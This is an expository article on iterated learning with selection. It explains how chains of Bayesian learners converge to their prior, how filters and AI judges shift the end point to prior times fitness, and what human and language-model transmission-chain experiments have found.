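# Iterated learning with selection: how filters and AI feedback change where successive models converge

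## Chains of learners, priors and filters

Iterated learning is a process in which each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner that learned in the same way. Children learn a language from adults who learned it as children, and songbirds pass on songs in the same way. The process now also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers train new language models partly on text that earlier models wrote. A scoring step usually selects only some of that text for training the next model, and this selection can change where the chain ends up.

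*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes an experiment with a chain of learners, a prior and a filter. A small language model writes 50,000 passages, each continuing a short opening. A larger model then scores every passage on whether a reader could extract answers from it, whether its statements fit together and whether its meaning survives a summary. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original small model on the top 70%, or 35,000 passages, and have it write the next 50,000. They repeat this for ten generations, where each generation is one trained model, or learner, in the chain.

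The larger model in this set-up is the judge, which scores or compares outputs. Commercial developers use related loops. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its Claude models generate and rank responses, and that both the responses and the rankings can go into training future versions of Claude. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains a model on preferences from another model or from the model itself, is a related method.

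### What a learner brings to the data

In this theory, a learner is anything that takes in data, settles on a hypothesis about where the data came from, and uses that hypothesis to produce new data. For a child, the hypothesis is a language. A language model's hypothesis is rarely written down. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples how concise, helpful or fond of rhyme a writer is.

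Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that a brief writer wrote the training text or that a lengthy one did. The *prior* is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing data, say 40% for brief and 60% for lengthy. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true. Suppose brief writers produce a short answer 90% of the time and lengthy writers 20% of the time, and the learner sees one short answer. The learner gets the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the data, by multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results so they sum to one. Brief gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and lengthy gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the posterior for brief is 0.36 / 0.48, or 75%.

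Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, suggest interpreting the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. A learner that gave brief a prior of only 5% would put it at just 19% after seeing the same short answer. The prior need not be innate. It includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to reach, including experience from other domains, memory limits and the biases of the learning method. For a trained model, the prior represents the model's tendencies before training on the new data.

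Neural networks do not literally carry out this arithmetic, and Guo and colleagues say their pipeline matches the Bayesian theory in structure but is not mathematically equivalent to it. The theory's predictions therefore need to be tested on real models.

### From one learner to a chain

Suppose a learner picks a hypothesis about style at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, and writes one answer in that style. The next learner, who has the same prior, learns from that answer and repeats the process. The styles form a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one, so the first learner's style can affect the third's only through the second's.

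With the numbers above, a brief writer has a brief successor about 68% of the time, and a lengthy writer has a brief successor about 21% of the time. If many such chains start with a lengthy writer, the share of brief writers over the next three generations is 21%, 31% and 36%. If they all start with a brief writer, the share is 68%, 53% and 46%. In both cases the share approaches 40%, where as many chains switch from brief to lengthy in each generation as switch from lengthy to brief.

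This mix of 40% and 60% is the chain's *stationary distribution*, the distribution over hypotheses or outputs that one more generation leaves unchanged. Some chains have more than one. For example, if learners copied their predecessor's style without error, any mix would be stationary, and a chain would keep its starting mix.

### Filters and fitness

So far, each learner has learned directly from the previous learner's output. A *filter* is any step that lets some outputs reach the next learner more often than others. For example, a generation might write 100 passages, 40 brief and 60 lengthy, and a judge might rank every brief passage above every lengthy one. A filter that keeps the top 70 then passes on all 40 brief passages but only 30 of the lengthy ones.

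*Fitness* is the relative rate at which a hypothesis or output passes the filter. Here all the brief passages pass and half the lengthy ones do, so brief passages have twice the fitness. Fitness depends on the batch as well as on the judge's taste. If the batch had contained 57 brief passages, the same rule would have admitted 13 of the 43 lengthy ones, and brief passages would have had more than three times the fitness.

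Discarding data counts as filtering in this sense only if some passages are more likely to survive than others. Guo and colleagues run one version of their pipeline that keeps a random 70% of the data. The next model gets less text, but every passage is equally likely to reach it, so all passages are equally fit.

### Where the idea came from

In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described chains of people in which each person studied a drawing or a story and reproduced it from memory for the next person to study. He called this the method of serial reproduction. In the chapter that introduces it, *Experiments on Remembering* (reissued in 1995), he says its purpose is to study the combined effect of changes made by many individuals. A rumour or a decorative design settles into its form in a group through a long series of such changes, and experiments on one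 person at a time cannot show that.

The modern theory grew out of a problem about language. People can understand the phrase "cyan pentagon" even if they have never encountered it, because its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts. Linguists call this property compositionality, and a natural explanation is that evolution favoured better communicators. In the late 1990s several researchers tried to do without that explanation. They wrote computer simulations in which artificial agents learned to pair signals with meanings from a sample of other agents' signals, then produced signals for further agents to learn from. *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2001) describes a model in which the agents' language evolved without natural selection or any reward for communicating successfully.

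Looking back on this work, Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, attributes much of the emergence of structure to a bottleneck, meaning that each learner sees only part of the language. A language of unrelated labels survives intact only if every learner meets every label, whereas a rule can survive a small sample because the learner can use it to rebuild the rest. However, the structure could have been in the learning programs from the start. This was hard to rule out because some simulations used neural networks and others used programs that inferred grammars, and nobody could say exactly what each had built in. Griffiths and Kalish avoided this problem by making every learner Bayesian, so that what the learner contributes is explicit in its prior.

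Iterated learning became relevant to language models once developers began training them on their own output. Ren and colleagues point to methods such as RAFT and ReST, in which a model generates examples, a re-ranking step favours some of them, and the model trains on the result. They also expect a good part of the future internet to be text written by models, which later models will learn from whether or not anyone planned it. They therefore borrowed cognitive scientists' existing theory of learners who learn from other learners. In their version, a new agent imitates its predecessor's data, refines what it has learned by using it on some task, and then transmits data to its successor. A filter can act during the refining phase.

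### Four questions to ask of any chain

Similar chains of learners can produce different end results, depending on where each learner starts, what it passes to the next, where filtering happens, and what enters from outside the chain.

In a chain of people, each participant is new. Guo and colleagues do the same with models by restarting from the original base model in every generation, so that only the text passes information from one generation to the next. A developer could instead keep training the latest model. Earlier rounds would then have already shaped the model's tendencies at the start of each new round, so the prior would change from round to round.

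Each generation of models may pass on text, as in RAFT and ReST, or evaluations of text, as when one model ranks the answers that another will train on. The theory was developed for learners that pass on examples, but Ren and colleagues argue that it still offers some insight when models pass on evaluations, provided the evaluations are counted as part of the data. In some versions of the theory, the amount of data also matters, because a learner relies more on its prior when the sample is small.

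The filter can be applied at several points. In the pipeline with the 70% cut, it removes whole passages between writing and training. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) covers a similar arrangement, in which a reward function (a rule that gives each output a numerical score) selects what the model retrains on. Ren and colleagues also consider a filter on hypotheses, which rules out any that fail at the task, regardless of the text they produced. The filter also depends on where the judge comes from. A separate judge can stay fixed while the models change, but a model that ranks its own answers filters them according to its own tendencies.

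Outside material can enter at any generation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which users choose the outputs they prefer, their preferences shift over time, and the developer can mix reference data into each round of training. Reference data that stays the same from round to round is an *anchor*, a fixed reference model or data set that pulls every generation back towards itself. A penalty on straying too far from one particular earlier model has a similar effect.

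### What does a judge add?

The brief and lengthy writers settled at 40% and 60%, exactly the prior they started with. This happened because, under idealised conditions, an unfiltered chain converges to its learners' prior. Griffiths and Kalish conclude that what passes down the chain will "ultimately come to mirror the minds of the learners". *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to measure what a language model expects before it has seen any evidence.

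A chain of learners comes to reflect the learners' prior, and the first writer's influence fades because the first writer acts only once. A judge can have a lasting influence because it acts in every generation, as the prior does.

Both forces act in a training loop with a judge, but the older literature on language evolution mostly studied them separately. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) describes work by the mathematician Martin Nowak and colleagues, who modelled populations in which speakers of more useful languages had higher fitness, but no language was easier to learn than any other. Griffiths and Kalish instead modelled learners with preferences, and gave all speakers equal fitness when they extended the analysis to whole populations. They warned that selection "could easily disrupt" their results.

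With the same prior and the same judge, the outcome can depend heavily on how faithfully learners copy the data they are shown. If learners ignore that data and always fall back on their prior, each generation writes 40 brief passages in 100. The judge that prefers brevity keeps the top 70, so brief passages make up 57% of what survives. This surviving mix is *prior times fitness*, the distribution that comes from multiplying each prior probability by its fitness and rescaling, and it stays the same in every generation. If learners instead copy the mix they are shown faithfully, brief passages are again 57% of what survives the first cut, but 82% after the second and 100% after the third.

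## Where a chain settles when nothing is filtered

Griffiths and Kalish proved that chains converge to the prior with any set of hypotheses, as in the example of the brief and lengthy writers. This holds when all learners share a prior, know how likely each hypothesis is to produce each piece of data, and pick a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability. Learners who pick this way are called *samplers*.

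### The calculation

Write q_ij for the probability that a learner ends up with hypothesis i when the previous learner held hypothesis j. The previous learner produces data d with probability P(d|j), and the new learner, after seeing d, picks i with probability P(i|d). Adding up over all the data the previous learner might have produced gives:

q_ij = Σ_d P(i|d) P(d|j)

Now suppose one generation already follows the prior, so that hypothesis j turns up with probability P(j). The share of chains that move from j to i is then:

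q_ij P(j) = Σ_d P(i|d) P(d|j) P(j) = Σ_d P(i|d) P(j|d) P(d)

The last step uses Bayes' rule, P(d|j) P(j) = P(j|d) P(d). Swapping i and j leaves the final expression unchanged, so as many chains move from j to i as from i to j, a property called *detailed balance*. Because this holds for every pair of hypotheses, each hypothesis keeps its share of the chains, and the prior is a stationary distribution. For the brief and lengthy writers, 12.7% of all chains move each way (40% × 31.7%, and 60% × 21.2%).

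Griffiths and Kalish prove the same result by a slightly different sum. They also point out that the chain is a case of Gibbs sampling, which statisticians have used since the 1980s to draw from complicated distributions. The sampler here alternates between two variables, the hypothesis and the data, redrawing each given the current value of the other.

The chain reaches the prior from any starting point only if learners can get from every hypothesis to every other, possibly over several generations. If two languages have no sentences in common and speakers make no mistakes, no learner ever switches between them. With some overlap or noise, learners can switch, and the starting point loses its influence.

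The derivation holds regardless of how much data each learner sees. The outputs also converge to the mix learners would produce if each drew a hypothesis directly from the prior. For the brief and lengthy writers, 48% of answers end up short.

### How fast the starting point fades

With two hypotheses, each generation multiplies the gap between the current share and the prior by 1 − q_12 − q_21, the second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. (The first eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to the stationary distribution.) For the writers, this factor is 1 − 0.21 − 0.32 = 0.47, so the gap roughly halves each generation.

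More data makes samplers settle much more slowly but doesn't change where they settle. If each learner saw five answers from the previous writer instead of one, it would identify that writer's style more reliably and switch less often. The factor would rise to about 0.91. A chain that began with a lengthy writer would then have a 25% chance of having a brief writer after ten generations, compared with 40% when each learner sees one answer.

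This matters for language models because their chains are short and pass on a lot of text. Guo and colleagues note that their 50,000 passages transmit more data than human experiments usually do, which slows the drift towards the learners' biases. After only ten generations, their chain may still depend heavily on its starting text.

The speed of convergence also varies with the subject. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* describes chains in which GPT-4 reads data in its prompt, makes a prediction, and then receives new data generated from that prediction. The model's weights never change. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question and estimated that the chains converged after two steps for a man's lifespan but only after eleven for a film's box-office takings.

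### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

A learner could instead be a *maximiser*, which always chooses the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. This gives the learner the best chance of matching the previous speaker, but the result no longer holds.

Griffiths and Kalish analyse a case with two languages. Suppose the languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and the prior gives the first language 60%. Samplers, who choose each language with its posterior probability, settle on the first language 60% of the time. Maximisers, who always choose the more probable language, settle on it about 95% of the time by Griffiths and Kalish's formula, because they choose it after every uninformative example, while samplers choose it after only 60% of them. Maximisers reach the same figure for any prior between 50% and 95%, so an observer could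 not infer the strength of their bias from the languages they speak.

In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths show how strongly maximisers can amplify a weak prior preference. Each language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, and is fully regular if all its meanings share a class. The prior only slightly favours regularity, and the four fully regular languages together have a prior probability of 2.3%. They make up 58% of the stationary distribution when each maximiser sees ten examples, and 84% when each sees three. The share rises because, with less data, the prior more often decides between languages that fit the examples almost equally well.

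But maximisers do not always exaggerate the prior. If the brief and lengthy writers were maximisers, each would adopt the brief style after seeing a short answer and the lengthy style after seeing a long one. Lengthy writers produce a short answer 20% of the time, while brief writers produce a long one only 10% of the time, so brief writers pass on their style more reliably. The chain would therefore settle on the brief style two-thirds of the time, even though the prior favours the lengthy style.

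It is not obvious which kind of learner a language model resembles. A model that samples its words at random may still have settled firmly on one style. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can be read as a form of maximising. Ren and colleagues assume that learners are maximisers, and conclude that a long chain puts all its probability on the hypothesis with the highest prior, or at least on a local peak. The kind of learner therefore determines whether a developer's model family keeps a minority style at its original share or loses it.

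### Several teachers, unequal priors and outside data

Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, keeps the samplers but lets each one learn from several members of the previous generation rather than just one. The model has two grammars, 5% noise and a prior of 60% for the first grammar. When each learner hears three utterances from a single teacher, the first grammar's share of the population settles at 60%. When the three utterances come from randomly chosen teachers, its share settles at 98% if the two grammars start equally common, but if it starts below about 45%, the second grammar takes over despite its lower prior.

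This happens because Smith's learners must choose a single grammar to explain everything they hear, even though their data comes from several people. If two utterances fit the first grammar and one fits the second, the first grammar is 19 times as likely on the evidence, so a two-to-one majority among speakers becomes a much larger majority among learners. More data strengthens the effect, the opposite of what happens with maximisers. Smith suggests that learners who knew their data came from several people might converge to the prior. A language model can represent many writers at once, so it may be closer to those learners than to the ones in the simulation.

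Learners with wrong assumptions about their data can distort a single chain as well. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2017) simulate jurors who each see the previous juror's vote and treat it as new evidence, although they all heard the same trial. Each juror starts out 60% in favour of the plaintiff, and the chain settles at 67%.

Another simulation in the same paper gives learners different priors instead of a shared one. Half have a strong prior that few sentences follow a grammatical rule, with a mean of 9%. The other half have a weak prior that most sentences follow it, with a mean of 67%. The average of the two means is 38%, but the chain settles at 27% because learners with strong priors barely respond to what they hear, while the others adapt to them. A chain that mixed different models could therefore end up closest to the model with the strongest prior,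 even if that model produced no more text than the others.

According to earlier work that Navarro and colleagues cite, if each learner also receives new facts from outside the chain, the chain settles nearer to the posterior, which is the prior updated with those facts.

Finally, a chain can avoid settling at the prior if the training sessions grow longer over the generations. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) imagines English speakers teaching one another Quenya, a language invented by Tolkien. If lessons have a fixed length, every generation has some fixed chance of slipping back towards English, the prior in this example, and over enough generations a slip is certain. But the chance of a slip falls exponentially with the length of the lesson. If the lesson for learner t grows in proportion to the logarithm of t, that chance can fall as fast as 1/t². The chances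 then add up to a finite total, which can be made as small as desired by starting with long enough lessons, so Quenya survives indefinitely with high probability.

### Chains of people

The theory predicts that chains with different starting points will end up in the same place. In 2007, psychologists tested this with 288 undergraduates, arranged in 32 families of nine generations. Each student learned from 50 pairs of bars to predict the length of one bar from the other, then made predictions for a set of test bars. Those predictions became the training data for the next student in the family. Depending on the family, the first student's pairs followed a rising line, a falling line or a U-shaped curve, or were random.

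By the end, 28 of the 32 families had converged on a rising line. Chazelle and Wang remark that teaching people about falling lines in this way has the opposite of its intended effect. The experiment is good evidence because earlier studies had shown that people find rising lines easiest to learn, so the researchers did not have to infer the prior from the result. Three families ended on a falling line and one did not settle. This fits a prior that gives falling lines a small probability, but two of the three had started with a falling line, and nine generations may have been too few.

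Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, applied the method to a question about real languages. They ran 30 chains of 13 people each. Each participant saw a few colours, each labelled with one of two to six invented words, then labelled all 330 colours in a standard array. A sample of those labels went to the next person. In 20 of the chains, the first person learned from a random assignment of words to colours.

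The researchers compared the results with the World Colour Survey, which recorded colour words in 110 languages of non-industrial societies. From the fourth generation onwards, the invented systems that started at random were on average no further from the surveyed languages than those languages were from one another. Shifting the finished systems along the range of hues made the match worse, so the match was not due only to neat categories.

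All the participants spoke English, which might have supplied the categories, so Xu and colleagues asked nine English speakers to label the same colours with six English words. The chains' colour systems stayed further from these English systems than the English systems were from one another, so the participants had not just reproduced their own colour words. This comparison cannot rule out a subtler influence of English, and Xu and colleagues say a proper control would need speakers of many languages.

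No one chose which participants to learn from, so the experiment shows what learning can do without selection. Xu and colleagues show that a chain of this kind settles at the same point as an infinite population in which all speakers are equally fit, which is described by a special case of the language dynamical equation.

### Chains of generative models

Ren and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral without changing any weights. The task was to work out which of five objects switch on a light. A model saw some examples, proposed one of 243 possible rules, and wrote new examples from that rule for the next generation. Over the generations, the models' uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero.

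This shows that each chain became confident, but a chain of samplers can also be confident at every step and still switch to a different rule later. A second experiment tested the influence of the prior more directly. The researchers renamed one object "screen" and added a remark to the prompt about turning the screen off, which made rules with the screen off more probable before the model saw any examples. They tried six strengths of this hint. When the examples gave little evidence against it, five of the six chains converged on "screen off", generally faster when the hint was stronger.

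The next test added the refining step, called the interaction phase. With failed hypotheses ruled out, a chain of maximisers should settle on the most probable of those that remain. Without the filter, the older of two GPT-3.5 versions ended with rules that explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples, compared with 7.7 when an external program checked each rule. The share of final rules with the screen off was 70% without the checker and 80% with it. The checker could not remove the bias towards these rules, because they fitted the examples as well as rules without the screen off did.

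The quality of the check mattered. When the same GPT-3.5 model checked its own rules, they explained 7.0 examples. For Claude 3 Haiku, self-checking raised accuracy from 6.4 to 7.0 but cut the share of chains that found the intended rule from 30% to 15%. The test had only ten intended rules, so the smaller differences may be noise.

In another test, the models invented acronyms, and their hidden tendency was to use common words. Each chain began with 20 examples, two to ten of them common words. With no filter, four of the five starting mixes ended with more than 90% common words, and the one that started with two ended at 44%. When the researchers passed on only uncommon words, the final share of common words was between 22% and 50%.

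Ren and colleagues also trained a model's weights. In each round, Llama 2 7B wrote several answers to each question, another language model acted as judge and ranked them for helpfulness, and the researchers trained Llama to favour the top answer over the bottom one. Llama's answers grew longer from round to round. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers limited their length without much loss of helpfulness, until the instruction became too strict. Ren and colleagues treat the growth as an existing bias that the loop amplified. But the judge ranked the answers in every round, and language models that judge answers tend to favour long ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the growth came from Llama rather than the judge.

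Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected an image generator to a model that describes images, with no judge in the loop. Each picture's description became the prompt for the next picture. They ran 100 varied prompts at seven levels of randomness, for 100 steps each. The 700 final descriptions fell into 12 clusters, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended in a luxurious red room.

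The clusters were largely the same at every level of randomness, so they seem to reflect the models more than the sampling settings. To find out which model mattered, the researchers tried four image generators with four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from step to step, while the choice of image generator accounted for 0.2%.

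These loops clearly lost most of what was in the prompt, but it is less certain that they sampled from a prior. A loop that did so would keep moving between scenes such as lighthouses and cathedrals, visiting each in proportion to its prior probability. In a few longer runs of 1,000 steps, which Hintze and colleagues did not analyse systematically, the scene from step 100 seemed to keep recurring. If that is typical, the original prompt may still determine which of the dozen scenes a loop gets stuck in.

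### Do the learners have to be Bayesian?

Neural networks are not exact Bayesian samplers, which is an obvious objection to applying any of this to language models. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge this for networks that learn by changing their weights, which is why they kept GPT-4's weights fixed. But keeping the weights fixed does not guarantee exact Bayesian sampling either.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show how a chain can produce what they call a "false prior". Suppose a model always predicts the proportion of heads it has just seen, so that after three heads in ten flips it predicts 30 in the next 100. It then sees ten simulated flips of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, and the process repeats. Eventually a run of ten comes up all heads or all tails, and the model makes the same prediction from then on. The average number of heads across many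 chains stays the same, so 30% of these chains end at all heads and 70% at all tails. The model has only copied proportions, though the result looks like a belief that coins are completely biased. Zhu and Griffiths had found this kind of two-peaked result with GPT-4 and interpreted it as the model's prior.

Varying the starting point helps distinguish copying from sampling. Cui and Yu tested six models this way, though not GPT-4. GPT-4o mini's final answers depended on the starting point, as expected from copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around one half wherever they began. GPT-4o always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads and so had only one place to get stuck. Reaching the same end point from every start therefore doesn't prove that a model is sampling. On a question about life expectancy, all six models converged to similar answers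 from different starts, so a model can behave like a sampler on one task and not on another.

Work on learners that are not Bayesian suggests that the broader pattern still holds. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reports a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which 300 generations of ten small neural networks learned meanings for quantifiers, words such as "all" and "most". Single networks learn monotone quantifiers more easily than others. A monotone quantifier, such as "at least three", stays true when more things fit the description. The population came to use monotone quantifiers from random starting points. The individual bias grew stronger over the generations, which is closer to what maximisers do than to what samplers do. Guo and colleagues argue that the dynamics need only imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction.

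There is also a mathematical reason to expect this. The transition probabilities q_ij exist for any learner, Bayesian or not. If the learning method stays the same and learners can get from every hypothesis to every other without falling into a fixed cycle, the chain has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it from any start. Bayes' rule is needed only to show that this distribution equals the prior. Someone could therefore predict a particular chain without knowing how the model works internally, by repeatedly training one copy on brief text and another on lengthy text and measuring how often each switches to the other style. The long-run share of the brief style equals the rate of switching from lengthy to brief divided by the sum of the two switching rates.

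## Adding a filter: when the result is prior times fitness

A filter changes one step of the chain. The previous learner holds hypothesis j and produces data d with probability P(d|j), as before, but the data passes the filter only with probability f(d). If it fails, the learner produces new data until some passes. The next learner is a sampler that treats the data it receives as unfiltered.

Griffiths and Kalish's proof assumes that data arrive in the mix the learner expects. A hidden filter changes that mix, so the chain no longer settles at the prior, but the method used for the unfiltered chain still shows where it settles. *Theoretical and Empirical Evidence for the Impact of Inductive Biases on Cultural Evolution* (2008) discusses how to add selective forces to these models.

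### The calculation with a filter

Write Z(j) for the average pass rate of the outputs that hypothesis j produces:

Z(j) = Σ_d P(d|j) f(d)

Among the outputs that get through, d turns up with probability P(d|j) f(d) / Z(j). The probability of moving from hypothesis j to hypothesis i is therefore:

q_ij = Σ_d P(i|d) P(d|j) f(d) / Z(j)

Without a filter, the moves between any two hypotheses balance when each hypothesis has a share equal to its prior. The division by Z(j) upsets that balance. Giving each hypothesis a share proportional to P(j) Z(j) cancels the division and restores it:

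q_ij P(j) Z(j) = Σ_d P(i|d) P(d|j) P(j) f(d) = Σ_d P(i|d) P(j|d) P(d) f(d)

Swapping i and j leaves the final expression unchanged, so detailed balance holds, and the stationary distribution is P(h) Z(h), normalized to sum to one. Z(h) is the fitness of hypothesis h, so the chain converges to prior times fitness. Similarly, the outputs that pass the filter converge to P(d) f(d), normalized, where P(d) is the distribution of outputs that an unfiltered chain would produce.

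For example, suppose learners give hypothesis A a prior of 80% and hypothesis B a prior of 20%. Each output is either "a" or "b". A learner with hypothesis A produces "b" 10% of the time, and a learner with hypothesis B produces it 90% of the time. The filter passes every "b" but only half of the "a"s. The pass rates are:

Z(A) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

Z(B) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95

Multiplying prior by fitness gives 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 for A and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for B. B's share is 0.19 / 0.63, or 30%, compared with 20% in the unfiltered chain.

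This is a modest change for a filter that throws away half of one kind of output. Even a filter that rejected every "a" would raise B's share only to 69%, because every learner would then see a single "b", and a learner who starts at 20% for B gives it a probability of 69% after seeing one "b". With one output per generation, the prior therefore limits what any filter can do.

### Conditions on the result

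The formula gives each hypothesis's share of generations, which can differ from its share of time. Suppose each attempt at an output takes a year. A learner with hypothesis A needs 1.8 attempts on average to produce an output that passes, and a learner with hypothesis B needs 1.05. Learners with hypothesis A therefore last longer, which exactly cancels the effect of the filter. Someone who checked in a randomly chosen year would find hypothesis B 20% of the time, as if there were no filter. This rarely matters with language models, because replacing a rejected passage takes little time.

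The formula also applies only to samplers. Maximisers in the same example would adopt B after any "b" and A after any "a". They would hold each hypothesis half the time without the filter, but would hold B 78% of the time with it. The filter would thus multiply the odds of B to A by 3.5, which is twice the ratio of the two pass rates, so multiplying the unfiltered result by fitness would underestimate the effect.

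Finally, f(d) must not depend on what else is in the batch. A rule that keeps the better of each learner's two outputs doesn't meet this condition. If it ranks "b" above "a", an "a" passes only when the other output is also an "a". The end point can still be calculated from the two switching rates. Under this rule, a learner with hypothesis A has a successor with hypothesis B 15% of the time, and a learner with B has a successor with A 31% of the time. B's share settles at 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.31), or 33%. Filters that depend on the batch matter more when variants compete in a population.

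### Why the amount of data now matters

Samplers in an unfiltered chain converge to the prior however much data they see, and more data only slows convergence. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish, in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information Transmitted*, likewise predicted that the amount of information passed between people would affect how fast that information changes. With a filter, the amount of data also affects where the chain converges.

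Suppose each learner in the example gives the next learner ten outputs instead of one, and all ten must pass the filter. The chance that all ten pass is 0.55^10 for A and 0.95^10 for B, so each pass rate enters the formula raised to the tenth power. The ratio between them grows from 1.7 to about 236. B started with a quarter of A's prior probability, so it ends up about 59 times as common as A, with a share of 98%. The sets that pass have the same distribution whether the learner replaces only a failed output or all ten.

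However, the chain may take a long time to get there. The table shows B's share in chains that start with hypothesis A.

| Outputs passed on per generation | B's share after 10 generations | B's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 42% | 56% |
| 10 | 7% | 98% |

With ten outputs, learners can nearly always tell which hypothesis the previous learner held, so they seldom switch. The gap between the current share and the final share takes about 90 generations to halve. In a short experiment, the filter could therefore appear to do almost nothing, even though its long-run effect is close to total.

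This slowness arises partly because the learner has only two hypotheses to choose from. After filtering, 18% of the outputs from a learner with hypothesis A are "b". The next learner must decide whether their source produces "b" 10% or 90% of the time, and it nearly always chooses 10%. A learner that could also consider 18% might adopt it straight away, and its successor might then move higher. A language model can represent such intermediate mixes, so large amounts of filtered text could change it quickly. The formula for the end point stays the same, with a prior and a pass rate for every possible mix.

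Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors, is predicted to sustain cultural variation*, analyse a similar filter in a model of human traditions. People choose a value on a continuous scale, such as how much to contribute to a public good. Fitness affects how likely others are to observe each value. Both the prior and the fitness curve are bell-shaped. The prior has mean u_p and variance v_p, the fitness curve has mean u_f and variance v_f, and each person observes N others. The population's average settles at:

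u = (u_p / v_p + N u_f / v_f) / (1 / v_p + N / v_f)

This is a weighted average of the value the prior favours and the value the filter favours, and the filter's weight grows in proportion to N. It is also the mean of the distribution obtained by multiplying the prior by the fitness curve N times, which matches the calculation with ten outputs.

Suppose learners' prior for answer length has a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and fitness peaks at 100 words, with a standard deviation of 100. The average length would settle at 180 words if each learner learned from one answer, 129 if it learned from ten and 104 if it learned from a hundred.

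Manning and colleagues model an infinite population in which everyone adopts a best estimate of the average behaviour, so variation shrinks until everyone has nearly the same value. A chain of samplers instead keeps moving between hypotheses. The two models therefore predict very different amounts of variation, even where they predict the same average.

Selection can also work without removing anything, if each learner tries to improve what it inherits. *Inductive Biases Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Thompson and Griffiths, 2019) models learners who estimate an existing design from noisy observations and then make a small change that raises its score. The estimate moves part of the way towards the average of the prior, and the change moves it part of the way towards the best design. If both movements cover a tenth of the remaining distance, the chain settles halfway between the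 prior average and the best design. More accurate copying reduces the movement towards the prior and brings the chain closer to the best design, much as extra data does under a filter.

### Learners who know about the filter

A learner who knows the filter can correct for it by replacing P(d|h), the probability that h produces d, with P(d|h) f(d) / Z(h), the probability that h's output is d given that it passed the filter. Griffiths and Kalish proved their result for any way of producing data, as long as learners know the resulting probabilities. This includes producing data and then applying a known filter, so the chain again settles at the prior.

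In the example, a learner who sees a "b" and does not know about the filter gives hypothesis B a probability of 69%. A learner who knows about the filter allows for the "a"s it removed and gives B 57%. After an "a", the correction lowers B's probability from 2.7% to 1.6%. These reductions bring B's long-run share from 30% back to exactly 20%. The correction works just as well with ten outputs, because the learner then allows for ten passes.

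Learners might also know that a filter exists but misjudge its strength. The same detailed-balance argument gives the end point if the learner's assumed pass rate is Y(h) and the true rate is Z(h):

share of h ∝ P(h) × Z(h) / Y(h)

A learner who assumes there is no filter sets Y to 1 for every hypothesis, which gives prior times fitness. If the learner is right about the filter, Y equals Z and the two cancel, leaving the prior. Correcting for a filter that does not exist pushes the chain away from the hypotheses that filter would favor. If learners in the example wrongly believed that half the "a"s were missing, B's share would fall to 13%, below its prior.

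Ordinary training on filtered text does not correct for the filter. It fits the model only to the passages the filter accepts. To correct fully, a learner would need to know how often the filter accepts the outputs of each hypothesis, including hypotheses whose outputs the learner has hardly seen. A model that reads examples in its prompt could in principle make a partial correction if the prompt explained how the examples were chosen. Most developers would not want this correction, because they add a filter to change what the model learns.

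### A judge who compares the new with the old

Prior times fitness is also the exact result for a judge who makes comparisons. In this arrangement, each generation produces a new candidate, and the judge chooses between it and the incumbent, the current holder of the place. Suppose the judge keeps the new candidate with probability:

f(new) / (f(new) + f(old))

If the new candidate has three times the incumbent's fitness, it replaces the incumbent 75% of the time. Otherwise, the incumbent stays for another round.

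Let the candidates be hypotheses, each chosen by a sampler who learned from the incumbent's unfiltered output. Without the judge, this chain satisfies detailed balance at the prior, so q_ij P(j) equals q_ji P(i). Now give each hypothesis a share proportional to P(j) f(j). The rate of moves from j to i is then proportional to:

q_ij P(j) × f(i) f(j) / (f(i) + f(j))

Both factors stay the same when i and j are swapped, so detailed balance holds and the chain settles at prior times fitness. If the judge's fitness values for A and B are 0.55 and 0.95, B's share is again 30%. But here it stays at 30% even if each learner sees ten outputs, because the judge makes only one comparison per generation. Predicting where a chain will settle therefore requires knowing how often selection acts in each generation, as well as how strongly.

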